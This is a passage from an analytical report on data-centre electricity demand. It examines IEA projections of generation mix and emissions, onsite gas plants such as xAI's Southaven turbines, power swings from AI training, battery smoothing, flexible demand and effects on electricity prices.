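| Total | 460 | 100% | about 1,045 | 100% |

Nuclear power's share falls despite the agreements, although its output for data centres rises by about 50 TWh. That increase doesn't require new reactors, because the IEA's method assigns data centres a larger share of existing reactors' output as they use a larger share of the electricity on a grid.

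The IEA now expects a larger role for gas than in its previous projection. In 2025 it expected renewables to meet nearly 50% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030, and gas and coal together to meet just over 40%. The shares in the table are about 40% for renewables and 50% for gas and coal. Projected renewable generation in 2030 is about 40 to 50 TWh lower than the earlier growth rate implied, although projected total consumption is the same. Spencer and Singh attribute the strong growth in gas to the growing number of planned gas plants, mainly in the United States.

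The *World Energy Outlook 2026* appears to project a larger share for gas in the United States. Kitson reports that gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, while the IEA's 2025 figures implied a little under half. Kitson also reports that coal will supply nearly half of data centres' electricity in China, down from almost 70% in 2024, and renewables around 70% in the European Union.

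### Why generation exceeds consumption

Power plants generated 460 TWh to supply data centres in 2024, about 11% more than the 416 TWh the data centres used. The IEA doesn't explain the gap, but it is almost certainly electricity lost in the grid or used by the power plants themselves.

World generation was also about 11% higher than world consumption in 2025, so the IEA seems to apply roughly average losses to data centres. This may slightly overstate their losses, because many large sites connect to high-voltage lines and avoid the local networks where much of the loss occurs.

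### Emissions

Data centres' emissions in these projections are the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that power plants release to supply them with electricity. They exclude gas leaks from wells and pipelines, and emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

The 2024 level follows from the generation mix. In the 2025 report, Spencer and Singh give world averages of 960 grams of CO₂ per kWh for coal and 390 for efficient gas plants:

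- coal: 138 TWh × 960 g/kWh = 132 million tonnes
- gas: 120 TWh × 390 g/kWh = 47 million tonnes.

The sum is about 180 million tonnes. In the April 2026 report, emissions double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which suggests a similar starting point. The 2025 report projected that emissions would peak at 320 million tonnes by 2030 and fall to 300 million in 2035. Projected electricity use in 2035 has hardly changed, so the extra 50 million tonnes must come from a dirtier generation mix.

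In November 2026 the IEA projected that data-centre emissions would rise 70% by 2030. Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026) reports that the agency linked the rise to growing use of fossil fuels for data centres in the United States and China. A 70% rise from 2024 would bring emissions to just over 300 million tonnes. If the IEA measured it from 2025, when emissions were probably around 200 million tonnes, the result would be closer to 350 million. The same projection has electricity use doubling, so emissions per kWh would still fall by about 15%.

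Spencer and Singh put data centres at about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. That share depends heavily on how much the rest of the sector emits. At the recent world average of 460 grams per kWh, the roughly 31,800 TWh generated worldwide in 2025 would have released about 14.6 billion tonnes, and data centres' 350 million tonnes would be 2.4% of that. If cuts in the rest of the sector lowered the total by a third, data centres' share would be 3.6%.

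Faster growth would probably also mean more emissions per kWh. In the 2025 version of the Lift-Off Case, long connection queues limited how much renewable power developers could add, so fossil fuels met most of the demand beyond the Base Case. Emissions peaked at nearly 1.5 times the Base Case's maximum.

### Counting by contract or by location

A company can calculate its data centre's emissions based on the local grid (location-based) or on the power contracts it has signed (market-based). The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies follow, calls for both figures, but companies tend to advertise the market-based one.

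The gap can be enormous. The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example uses 876 GWh a year. On an average American grid, at 350 grams per kWh, its emissions depend on the method:

| Method | Electricity counted as grid supply | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 876 GWh | 307,000 tonnes |
| Contract, matched hourly | 511 GWh | 179,000 tonnes |
| Contract, matched annually | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of contract-based counting say it rewards companies for paying for clean power. Under location-based counting, a company that finances a solar farm reports almost the same emissions as a neighbour that finances no clean power, because the new plant barely changes the grid average. Some companies want to go further and count the emissions their purchases avoid. The solar farm in the example would avoid about 340,000 tonnes a year if it displaced gas and 840,000 if it displaced coal, so a purchase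 in a coal-heavy region could avoid far more emissions than one next to the data centre.

Critics reply that a midday surplus doesn't stop a gas plant from running for the data centre at night, and that a distant solar farm may not be able to send the data centre any power. A claim of zero emissions also misleads grid planners, who have to provide for the actual load. The IEA's location-based method is the right one for estimating how much fuel power plants burn for data centres. It includes part of the benefit of PPAs, since any new plant they finance enters the grid mix. But it uses averages, and the plants that respond to extra demand are often dirtier than the average.

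Hourly matching with plants on the same grid would address the critics' points about time and place, but it wouldn't show whether the contract led to any new clean power. Susquehanna could generate about 15 TWh a year for Amazon, which could count all of it as emissions-free in every hour. But the reactors previously supplied other customers, and if gas plants made up the difference for them, those plants would release about 6 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. The restart at Three Mile Island, by contrast, would add electricity the grid doesn't have now.

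## Gas-fired power plants built at data centres

A data centre takes one to two years to build but often waits several times as long for a grid connection, and a power purchase agreement doesn't shorten that wait. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* puts the usual wait at about seven years. Some developers therefore plan their own power plants beside the data centre, almost always fuelled by gas.

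The IEA describes several arrangements:

- **Sole supply:** the data centre has no grid connection.
- **Bridge:** the plant runs until a connection arrives, then serves as backup or helps the grid at busy times.
- **Hybrid:** the plant and a grid connection supply the data centre together.

Other developers put a data centre next to an existing power station with a grid connection. That saves time but adds no new supply.

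Many planned onsite plants use aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, or reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a very large car engine. Both start quickly, and developers can install them in small units. A few projects use fuel cells, particularly where limits on noise and air pollution are strict. Most operators still prefer a grid connection, according to the IEA.

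### The Tennessee project

The largest data centre so far to use onsite generation as its main source of electricity is in Tennessee. According to the IEA, it initially used more than 400 MW of gas turbines as a temporary supply in 2024 and 2025. The owner scaled these down when a 150 MW grid connection opened, with 150 MW of batteries as backup.

The IEA doesn't name the owner, but the description fits Colossus 1 in Memphis, the first large data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company began with 18 mobile turbines in summer 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). According to Our Tupelo's copy of the article, xAI will use them until it finishes a permanent gas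 plant there in early 2027.

In Southaven, then, temporary onsite power is leading to another onsite plant instead of a grid connection. Vincent (2026) reports in *Power First* that onsite generation is similarly shifting from backup to permanent supply across the industry.

### How much capacity developers plan

The IEA gives several totals for planned onsite gas plants, all based on a database kept by Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit organisation that tracks energy projects. They look inconsistent but fit together:

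- 5.6 GW under construction + 70 GW in development = about 76 GW, the "more than 75 GW" from which the IEA drew its satellite sample
- 76 GW + 21 GW of earlier proposals = 97 GW, the US total
- 97 GW + 13 GW in other countries = 110 GW, the "over 100 GW" planned worldwide.

Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) confirms the 97 GW figure for the United States at the end of 2025.

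Onsite plants for American data centres account for over a third of new gas capacity in the United States, though one sentence in the IEA's report seems to put them at over a third of the world total. Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world for new gas* (2026) counted 252 GW of gas plants in development in the United States and 1,047 GW worldwide. The 97 GW of onsite plants was therefore 38% of the American total and 9% of the world total.

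### What satellite images show

The IEA used satellite images to check progress at 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 | GW in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nearly 90% | 75% | 37.5 |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% | 5 |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | 5% | 2.5 |

About a fifth of the capacity was in site preparation or had visible structures by February 2026. The 5.5 GW with visible structures is close to the 5.6 GW that the database listed as under construction, so the sample probably includes most of the plants where construction had begun.

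Work began on roughly 7 GW during the year, but the completed share didn't rise. About 3 GW already had visible structures in February 2025, and little of that can have been finished by February 2026. The percentages are rounded and the sample is small, but they don't suggest that developers can build large plants in a few months.

### Why 1 GW of demand needs more than 1 GW of turbines

Data centres typically aim to have power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time. The lower target allows about five minutes without power a year. Grids in advanced economies are less reliable, with average outages ranging from a few minutes a year to between five and ten hours. Data centres on the grid therefore use batteries and backup generators during outages.

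A single gas turbine is far less reliable than a grid, so a data centre that relies on turbines needs spare ones. The IEA puts a turbine's availability at 85% to 95%, which means breakdowns and maintenance take it out of service for 18 to 55 days a year.

The following calculation is an illustration, not the IEA's own. Suppose a data centre needs a constant 1 GW from turbines of 100 MW each. It runs short whenever fewer than ten are available. If it has *n* turbines, each available with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the binomial formula gives

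probability of a shortfall = sum, for *k* from 0 to 9, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* turbines are available. With 95% availability, the results are:

| Turbines | Total capacity | Time short of power per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 146 days |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 7 days |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
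| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

Sixteen turbines therefore meet the 99.999% target. If availability is 85%, 21 turbines miss the target by a fraction of a second a day, so 22 are needed. They meet it comfortably and bring total capacity to 2.2 GW.

Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. The table compares three turbine sizes using the same formula and the IEA's capital costs.

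| Turbine size | Capacity needed at 95% availability | Capacity needed at 85% | Cost per kW | Total cost at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 1.4 GW | 1.8 GW | $2,500 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 MW | 1.6 GW | 2.2 GW | $2,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 200 MW | 2.0 GW | 2.8 GW | $1,650 | $3.3 billion |

The two effects nearly cancel out, so a developer has little to lose by choosing whichever size it can get soonest.

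The IEA itself estimates that 1 GW of demand needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW "or more" of capacity, an overbuild of 30% to 70%. Most rows of the table require more than that to meet the 99.999% target. The IEA's range is consistent with a plant of 50 MW turbines that is about as reliable as an ordinary grid. With 95% availability, 1.3 GW of these turbines would fall short of demand for about two hours a year, and with 85% availability, 1.65 GW would do so for just over one hour. The data centre would still need batteries or backup generators for those hours.

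The formula overstates the need in one respect because it treats maintenance as random, whereas an operator can service turbines one at a time and avoid periods of high demand. But the formula also assumes that turbines never fail for a shared reason, and turbines on a single gas pipeline can all stop together. If the pipeline failed for one day every ten years, the data centre would lose power for an average of 144 minutes a year, nearly 30 times what the 99.999% target allows, however many turbines it had. Developers can protect against this with turbines that also burn liquid fuel, on-site fuel tanks or separate diesel generators, all of which add cost.

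### What the electricity costs

The IEA compares onsite gas with grid power by levelised cost, which is the cost of building, fuelling and running a plant divided by all the electricity it produces.

| | Onsite gas, per MWh | Grid price for large industrial users, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $180–220 at 85% availability | As low as $60 in states such as Texas and Louisiana |
| Europe | About $190–300 at the reliability of local grids | $150 on average in the European Union |

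Developers plan so few of these plants in Europe because gas is more expensive there. A turbine that is 40% efficient burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas to generate each MWh. That gas costs $34 at the IEA's assumed US price of $4 per MBtu, and $102 at Europe's 2025 average of $12.

The American figure of $180 to $220 per MWh is harder to reproduce. On the IEA's other assumptions, 22 turbines of 100 MW would cost $4.4 billion. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, this comes to about $415 million a year, plus $44 million for operation and maintenance. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 70% uses 6.1 TWh a year, so these costs come to $75 per MWh. Fuel brings the total to about $110 per MWh.

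The IEA doesn't state how many years it assumes the plant will run. If the investment were recovered in five to seven years, the cost would be $175 to $215. That assumption would suit a temporary plant, whose owner may have little use for it once a grid connection is available, but it would overstate the cost of a permanent one. Even a cost of $110 is nearly twice the cheapest grid price.

### Whether onsite plants save time

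Developers can afford expensive electricity because the rest of an AI data centre costs so much more. Paying $200 instead of $60 per MWh would add about $860 million a year to the electricity bill of a 1 GW site that cost $40 billion to $50 billion to build. Most of that investment is in computing equipment with a useful life of around five years. If a company has already bought its servers, each year without power wastes several billion dollars of their value. A company that delays buying them avoids this loss but gives up a year of revenue, possibly to a competitor.

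This argument holds only if the onsite plant opens sooner. The IEA doubts that it will in many cases, because buyers wait about five years for gas turbines, permits are complicated and some regions have limited pipeline capacity. In the executive summary, the IEA more specifically questions whether onsite generation is faster "at scale".

Small units have started running sooner. xAI was running mobile turbines in Southaven at least a year and a half before its permanent plant was due. Other developers are switching to engines, which manufacturers can make and install much faster than large turbines, according to a Global Energy Monitor analysis by Martos (2026). Engine capacity planned for American data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. In December, Proctor (2026) reported that ERock, a Houston company, had agreed to supply onsite generators for a 486-MW data-centre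 campus in Texas.

Onsite plants of a few hundred megawatts can supply a data centre sooner than a grid connection can. Nobody has yet shown this for a plant of several gigawatts. Engines and simple-cycle turbines also use more gas per MWh than the combined-cycle plants that utilities usually build.

### Progress since April 2026 and the outlook for 2030

The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity at data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for spare turbines, this could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand.

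Plans have grown quickly since that projection. Martos counted 189 GW of gas plants for American data centres in August 2026, almost double the 97 GW at the end of 2025. Capacity under construction had reached 16.9 GW, about three times the figure in the IEA's report. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, since Global Energy Monitor described the plants as onsite in January, but its August count also includes offsite plants that mainly serve data centres.

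Gabbatiss (2026), in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*, reports the IEA's finding that plants dedicated to American data centres accounted for more investment in new gas turbines than any country except the United States as a whole. The finding covers final investment decisions made between the start of 2025 and March 2026.

If builders finish the 16.9 GW by 2030, that capacity alone will exceed the bottom of the IEA's range, without counting the plants already running. The upper half of the range now looks more likely than the lower half.

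The 189 GW total is a much poorer guide. More than half of the capacity has no named manufacturer, and nearly a quarter has no start year. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) cites an estimate by Michael Thomas, founder of the research firm Cleanview, that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically begun operating. At that rate, developers would complete about 57 GW, twice the top of the IEA's range. Many of those plants would open after 2030, though, because a large turbine ordered in late 2026 might not arrive until 2031.

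The IEA also projects that onsite plants could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. In the Base Case, American data centres use about 200 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. At 50% capacity utilisation, that requires about 46 GW of new capacity, 13% of which is 6 GW. The IEA doesn't explain how this fits with 9 to 20 GW of demand, mostly in the United States.

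### Emissions and air pollution

Estimates of the plants' carbon dioxide emissions depend mainly on how many get built. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) describes a large national increase. *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that about 60 planned data centres with 97 GW of their own generation would emit more than 200 million tonnes a year. That count comes from Cleanview and matches Global Energy Monitor's earlier total by coincidence.

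The IEA's projection implies much lower emissions. At a 70% load factor, 9 to 20 GW of demand would require 55 to 123 TWh of electricity a year. Generating it would emit 25 to 55 million tonnes of CO₂ a year at about 450 grams per kWh, which is typical of a turbine that is 40% efficient.

Local air pollution has caused more immediate disputes, above all in Southaven. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and residents have also complained of constant noise. Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, so xAI could start its turbines without one. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that the state approved a permit for the permanent plant in March 2026, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The permit covers 41 turbines, according to Parameter's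 *Mississippi greenlights xAI natural gas plant amid local resistance and legal threats*.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April over 27 turbines that it says needed permits under the federal Clean Air Act. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports that the suit seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation. A full year at that rate would cost about $45 million, or 0.2% of the $20 billion xAI is investing in Mississippi, so an order to stop the turbines would matter far more to the company than the penalties.

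Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says the federal Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* that Mississippi argues the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment.

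In October the court refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI, Earthjustice announced. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law. If the NAACP wins, developers elsewhere may have to wait for permits before starting mobile turbines, which would cancel some of the time onsite power was meant to save.

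## Power swings, batteries and flexible demand

A gas plant that is a data centre's only source of power must match every change in the site's demand, but AI servers can change their demand faster than any turbine can respond. Sites with a grid connection pass these changes on to the grid unless other equipment absorbs them. Spencer and Singh trace the problem to racks that draw far more power than before and chips that work in step.

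### Denser racks

A rack is a cabinet of servers that takes up less than a square metre of floor. The IEA gives these figures for Nvidia's designs:

| Design | Power per chip | Chips per rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | 400 W | 32 | 13 kW |
| Blackwell (current in early 2026) | 1,000 W | 72 | 130 kW |
| Rubin (announced) | – | – | 600 kW |

At 600 kW, a box the size of a household fridge would have the same peak demand as about 65 homes. The 600 kW figure may be for Rubin Ultra, a later version that the IEA's chart lists separately.

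The tenfold rise from Ampere to Blackwell is probably overstated. Both rack figures are meant to include processors, networking and storage, but the 32 Ampere chips alone would use 12.8 of the 13 kW. In the Blackwell rack, the other equipment takes 58 of the 130 kW. If it took the same share of an Ampere rack, that rack would have drawn about 23 kW, and the increase would be less than sixfold.

Designers pack chips close together so the chips can exchange data quickly and work as a single computer. This concentrates their heat too much for air to remove easily, so dense racks increasingly use liquid cooling.

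### Why demand jumps

To train a large model, a company splits the calculations among thousands of accelerators. Each one works on its share, then they all exchange results before starting the next step. They use much less power during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a design for a rack's power supply, reports an almost instant 80% drop for an Nvidia H100. Power use also changes sharply when a training job starts, fails or pauses to save its progress.

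The swings are large because the chips change their power use at the same time. If 10,000 chips of 1,000 W each cut their power by 80% at the same moment, demand falls by 8 MW. If each chip paused at its own random times, the typical variation in total demand would be about 100 times smaller, because most of the increases and decreases would cancel out.

In one case that Spencer and Singh cite, a block of a data centre used for AI training went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative gas turbine, one of the faster kinds, can change its output by about 50% of its capacity per minute. A 30 MW turbine already producing 6 MW would therefore need 96 seconds to catch up. To follow the jump as it happened, the site would need an absurd amount of capacity:

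24 MW ÷ (50% per minute × 0.25 seconds) = about 11,500 MW.

But the energy missing during those 96 seconds is small. If the turbine's output rises steadily, the shortfall is 24 MW × 96 seconds ÷ 2, or 0.32 MWh. A battery can supply that easily, provided it can deliver 24 MW at once.

### Effects on the grid

A large grid can absorb a single jump of 24 MW, but a load that pulses regularly causes more trouble. The generators on a grid tend to swing slightly against one another at certain natural rates, and pulses at one of those rates can amplify this motion. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines these slow pulses and notes that training can add faster ones, at 5 to 30 cycles per second. It uses representative load patterns because measurements from real sites are scarce. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power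 Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports that sudden steps in demand can also set off twisting vibrations that endanger generators.

Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) discusses this event together with the rapid power swings of AI training, but the load disconnected because it was sensitive to voltage, so smoother training would not have prevented it. Equipment that protects each data centre can destabilise the shared grid, because power plants are suddenly producing too much when that much demand disappears.

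### Smoothing the load

No single device suits every kind of swing, so operators combine several.

| Duration of the swing | Remedy | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Capacitors | Absorb and release small amounts of energy very quickly, which also spares batteries from constant cycling |
| Seconds to minutes | Rack batteries and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) | Smooth changes in demand and keep servers running until backup generators start |
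| Minutes or longer | Larger battery systems | Give turbines time to catch up and can reduce the site's draw from the grid at busy times |
| Pauses in computing | Software | Keeps chips busy so that demand doesn't fall |

*EasyRider* builds energy storage into each rack's power supply. When the rack's demand drops by 80%, the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. The operator doesn't have to alter its software or models. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* similarly proposes a power supply with an active filter, and illustrates it with a power trace from H100 chips.

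Software can reduce power swings without new equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that runs dummy calculations whenever training would leave the chips idle. The calculations use only data in the chips' own registers, so they don't compete with the training job for memory. On a very large training cluster, the program completely eliminated the power pulses caused by training.

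Using software to keep a chip's power draw steady wastes electricity. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 W while computing and 200 W while waiting, and waits 10% of the time. Its average draw is 920 W. Software that fills every pause raises the average to 1,000 W, an increase of nearly 9%. A battery that loses a tenth of the energy passing through it could level the same load for less than 1% extra. Software is therefore a reasonable stopgap, but it becomes expensive at a site that runs for years.

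Most data centres also have spare electrical capacity. EPRI found that hyperscale sites used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, and smaller colocation sites used 57%. Spencer and Singh regard this headroom as a useful buffer. It helps keep a jump in power use within the equipment's limits, but it doesn't slow the jump.

### 800-volt direct current

Very dense racks also strain the wiring inside the building. With conventional designs, the equipment that delivers power could take up as much space as the computers. The industry's answer is to distribute electricity as 800-volt direct current (DC) instead of the usual 400-volt alternating current (AC).

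Power is voltage multiplied by current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. A 600 kW rack on a DC supply draws 1,500 amperes at 400 volts and 750 at 800. The electricity that a cable turns into heat depends on the square of the current:

loss = current² × resistance.

Halving the current cuts the loss in the same cable to a quarter. Alternatively, the designer can accept the original loss and use a cable with four times the resistance, which needs only a quarter of the copper. This is the source of the IEA's factor of four. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a thinner cable also has less surface to release heat.

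The switch to DC saves energy by reducing the number of conversions between AC and DC. Grids supply AC, while chips and batteries use DC. A conventional data centre may convert electricity back and forth several times before it reaches the chip, losing some each time. If each conversion is 97% efficient, four conversions deliver 89% of the electricity and two deliver 94%.

Much of the technology comes from electric vehicles and renewable energy. One important component, the solid-state transformer, uses semiconductors to change the voltage. It needs 70% less material than a traditional transformer and gives finer control, but current designs are harder to cool and often have a lower peak efficiency than good liquid-filled transformers. Large versions are not yet on the market.

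Spencer and Singh expect even some AI sites to keep using 400-volt AC for now. The case for switching depends on operators buying large numbers of ultra-dense racks within a few years.

### How much battery capacity

The IEA expects UPS battery capacity worldwide to grow by more than 100 GW by 2030, roughly in line with data-centre capacity, because nearly every site needs short-term backup. It expects longer-lasting battery systems, which can smooth the load and help the grid, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030.

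The second group is still small, at about 4% of installed data-centre capacity in 2025 and 9% to 11% of the 226 GW in the Base Case for 2030. The United States will have about half of the 2030 amount, or 10 to 12 GW, alongside more than 90 GW of large batteries connected directly to the grid.

These figures give the batteries' projected power but not how long they can sustain it, which also affects how much they could contribute to the grid. A 100 MW battery that lasts 15 minutes can smooth a training load, but it's little use during a four-hour evening peak.

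### What flexible demand could achieve

Smoothing deals with changes in power draw over seconds. Flexible demand means reducing a site's draw from the grid for hours at a time when supply is short, and it could help with the long wait for grid connections.

Power systems need enough plants and lines for the highest demand of the year, so much of that capacity stands idle at other times. Suppose a region can reliably supply 100 GW, and its demand exceeds 95 GW in only 50 hours a year. The region could add a 5 GW data centre without building any new power plants if the data centre stopped drawing from the grid during those hours.

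In its 2025 report, the IEA found that existing electricity systems could take all the data centres it expects by 2035 if their demand were flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, or 9 to 88 hours.

The finding shows how much a little flexibility could achieve, but some problems would remain. Existing plants would have to run more and burn more fuel in the remaining hours. The difficult hours may also fall in one long heatwave or cold spell, which would drain a battery. And spare capacity across a region doesn't help if the lines serving a particular cluster of data centres are full.

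Operators can provide flexibility by switching to on-site batteries or generators, turning down cooling and other auxiliary equipment, or delaying computing work and moving it to another region. Turning down cooling offers the least flexibility at modern sites. Hyperscale data centres have an average PUE of 1.13, so overhead accounts for only 12% of their electricity use, and they can't do without most of it for long.

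### Why operators hesitate

Moving computing work is the hardest of the three. A colocation operator often doesn't know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it can't tell which jobs could wait. Contracts may impose heavy penalties for interruptions. The operator's expensive chips also earn nothing while idle.

An advanced AI data centre has a capital cost of at least $4,000 per kilowatt a year. Shutting it down for 1% of the year therefore wastes at least $40 per kilowatt in idle equipment and saves about $9 of electricity at 10 cents per kWh. To break even, the owner would need a payment of at least roughly $350 for every megawatt-hour it didn't use, several times an ordinary electricity price.

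A faster connection is worth far more because, if the servers are already paid for, a year without power wastes as much as a hundred years of 1% shutdowns. This supports Spencer and Singh's view that quicker grid access will persuade more operators than payments for cutting demand. They also recommend agreeing in advance how long and under what conditions a grid operator may reduce a site's supply, and labelling computing jobs by urgency.

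### How much work can wait

In *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, published in October 2026, the think-tank Ember is much less optimistic about moving computing work. It estimates that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to move work by 2030. In seven of the nine markets it examined, this would cut peak electricity demand by less than 0.6%. About 87% of capacity will run cloud services, company IT systems and AI inference, which have to respond immediately. Training is easier to postpone, but it accounts for the smallest share of capacity.

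Ember's estimate is compatible with the IEA's because they measure different things. The IEA calculated what flexibility would achieve if data centres provided it by any means, while Ember estimated how much they could provide by moving work. Three per cent of the IEA's projected 226 GW is about 7 GW, well below the 20 to 25 GW of batteries the IEA expects, so most flexibility will probably have to come from on-site equipment. Ember's *Data centres for grids* likewise concludes that on-site generation offers more relief than shifting work, although its value depends on what developers build. Diesel generators and batteries both reduce the draw from the grid, but diesel generators pollute the local air.

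The 3% figure is uncertain because data on data centres are limited and Ember took assumptions from the literature. It may be too low if AI agents become a large part of inference, because an agent working unattended overnight could often pause for an hour, while someone waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay of a minute.

### Trials and grid rules

So far, the clearest test results concern smoothing. The software trial on the 100 MW-scale cluster showed that an operator can remove training pulses on real hardware. Work on flexibility over hours has involved more organising than measurement. The IEA mentioned several pilot projects in April 2026 without giving results. In September, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote data centres that adjust their demand to grid conditions, according to Nvidia's announcement (Parker 2026, *Emerald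 AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). The founders hope that flexible sites will get larger grid connections sooner. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because data centres need power to run the chips it sells.

Grid operators have started to limit how quickly large loads may change. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes three forms these limits can take. A rule can require a site to dampen its oscillations by a certain amount, to keep its power swings under a single cap, or to meet different caps for slow and fast swings. The third form best reflects the physics, because a modest swing can do more harm than a large one if it repeats at a generator's natural frequency.

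Rules on flexibility are less settled. In *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, Trabish (June 2026) reported that data-centre companies were willing to accept flexible terms for a faster connection, but that they and the utilities still lacked common operating guidelines. Without such guidelines, a developer can't easily judge how often it would lose power, and a utility can't count on reduced demand when it plans its network.

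More than 2,500 GW of projects were stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. More flexible connections, together with technologies that let existing lines carry more power, could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them. Both figures cover wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, and include the duplicate and speculative requests that inflate every queue.

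Evidence that the new rules work is still limited. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a November review covering 17 markets, found most policies for speeding up connections too recent to evaluate. It found stronger evidence for financial commitments. For example, a new tariff at Ohio Power cut requested demand from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Such a tariff removes weak projects from the queue but doesn't make the remaining ones flexible.

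Ireland has gone further by requiring new data centres to provide their own generation. BloombergNEF expects developers to meet the rule largely with gas plants, though they must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity. The gas plants can relieve the grid on still winter evenings, when the renewable electricity may be unavailable.

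## Whether data centres raise electricity prices

Ohio's tariff and Ireland's generation rule are meant to protect the grid and keep other customers' bills from rising. Spencer and Singh report that household electricity prices rose faster than inflation between January 2019 and December 2025 in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Korea. Much of that increase followed the energy crisis of 2022, which had little to do with data centres. A new data centre can raise or lower what other customers pay, depending mainly on how much spare capacity the grid has.

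### How new demand raises prices

Most wholesale markets pay every generator the price of the most expensive plant needed at the time. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of all the electricity sold, including what existing customers were already using.

Suppose a region needs 10,000 MW at busy times and can get it from plants that cost up to $30 per MWh. A new data centre adds 500 MW, so the region has to start older gas plants that cost $80. If this happens in 500 hours a year, the extra cost to existing customers is

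10,000 MW × 500 hours × $50 = $250 million.

If they use 50 TWh a year, they pay an extra $5 per MWh, or half a cent per kWh. Fixed-price contracts would protect some of them for a time.

Congested power lines can have the same effect within a single city. Suppose a city uses 950 MW and can import up to 1,000 MW at $30 per MWh. A 100 MW data centre raises demand to 1,050 MW, so a local plant that costs $70 per MWh to run has to supply the last 50 MW. In a market with local prices, everyone in the city pays $70. Existing customers pay $38,000 more per hour, although generating the last 50 MW locally costs only $2,000 more per hour than importing it would.

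New power plants and lines eventually relieve such shortages, but they take years to build, and customers have to pay for them over decades.

### How new demand lowers prices

Paying for power plants and networks usually makes up 40% to 60% of an electricity system's costs. In the short term, these costs hardly depend on how much electricity customers use, so higher sales reduce these costs per unit of electricity.

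The following example starts with a system in which fixed costs are half of the total. A data centre then increases sales by 10%.

| | Before | With the data centre, no new investment | With the data centre and new investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 TWh | 22 TWh | 22 TWh |
| Fixed costs per year | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Fixed costs per MWh | $50 | $45.50 | $54.50 |
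| Fuel and other variable costs per MWh | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Average cost per MWh | $100 | $95.50 | $104.50 |

The average cost falls by 4.5% if the system can supply the data centre without new investment, and rises by 4.5% if the data centre requires new investment costing $200 million a year. It stays the same if the investment costs $100 million a year, or $50 for each MWh the data centre uses. If variable costs stay the same, a new customer lowers the average price whenever it adds less fixed cost per MWh than existing customers pay.

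### Load factor and capacity utilisation

A system's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand. Data centres draw power much more steadily than households do. In a UK dataset that Spencer and Singh use, large data centres have load factors of roughly 75% to 90%.

Steady demand helps spread fixed costs. If a region has average demand of 60 GW and a peak of 100 GW, its load factor is 60%. Adding a constant 10 GW raises this to 64% (70 ÷ 110). But the peak also rises by 10 GW, so a region without spare capacity has to build more.

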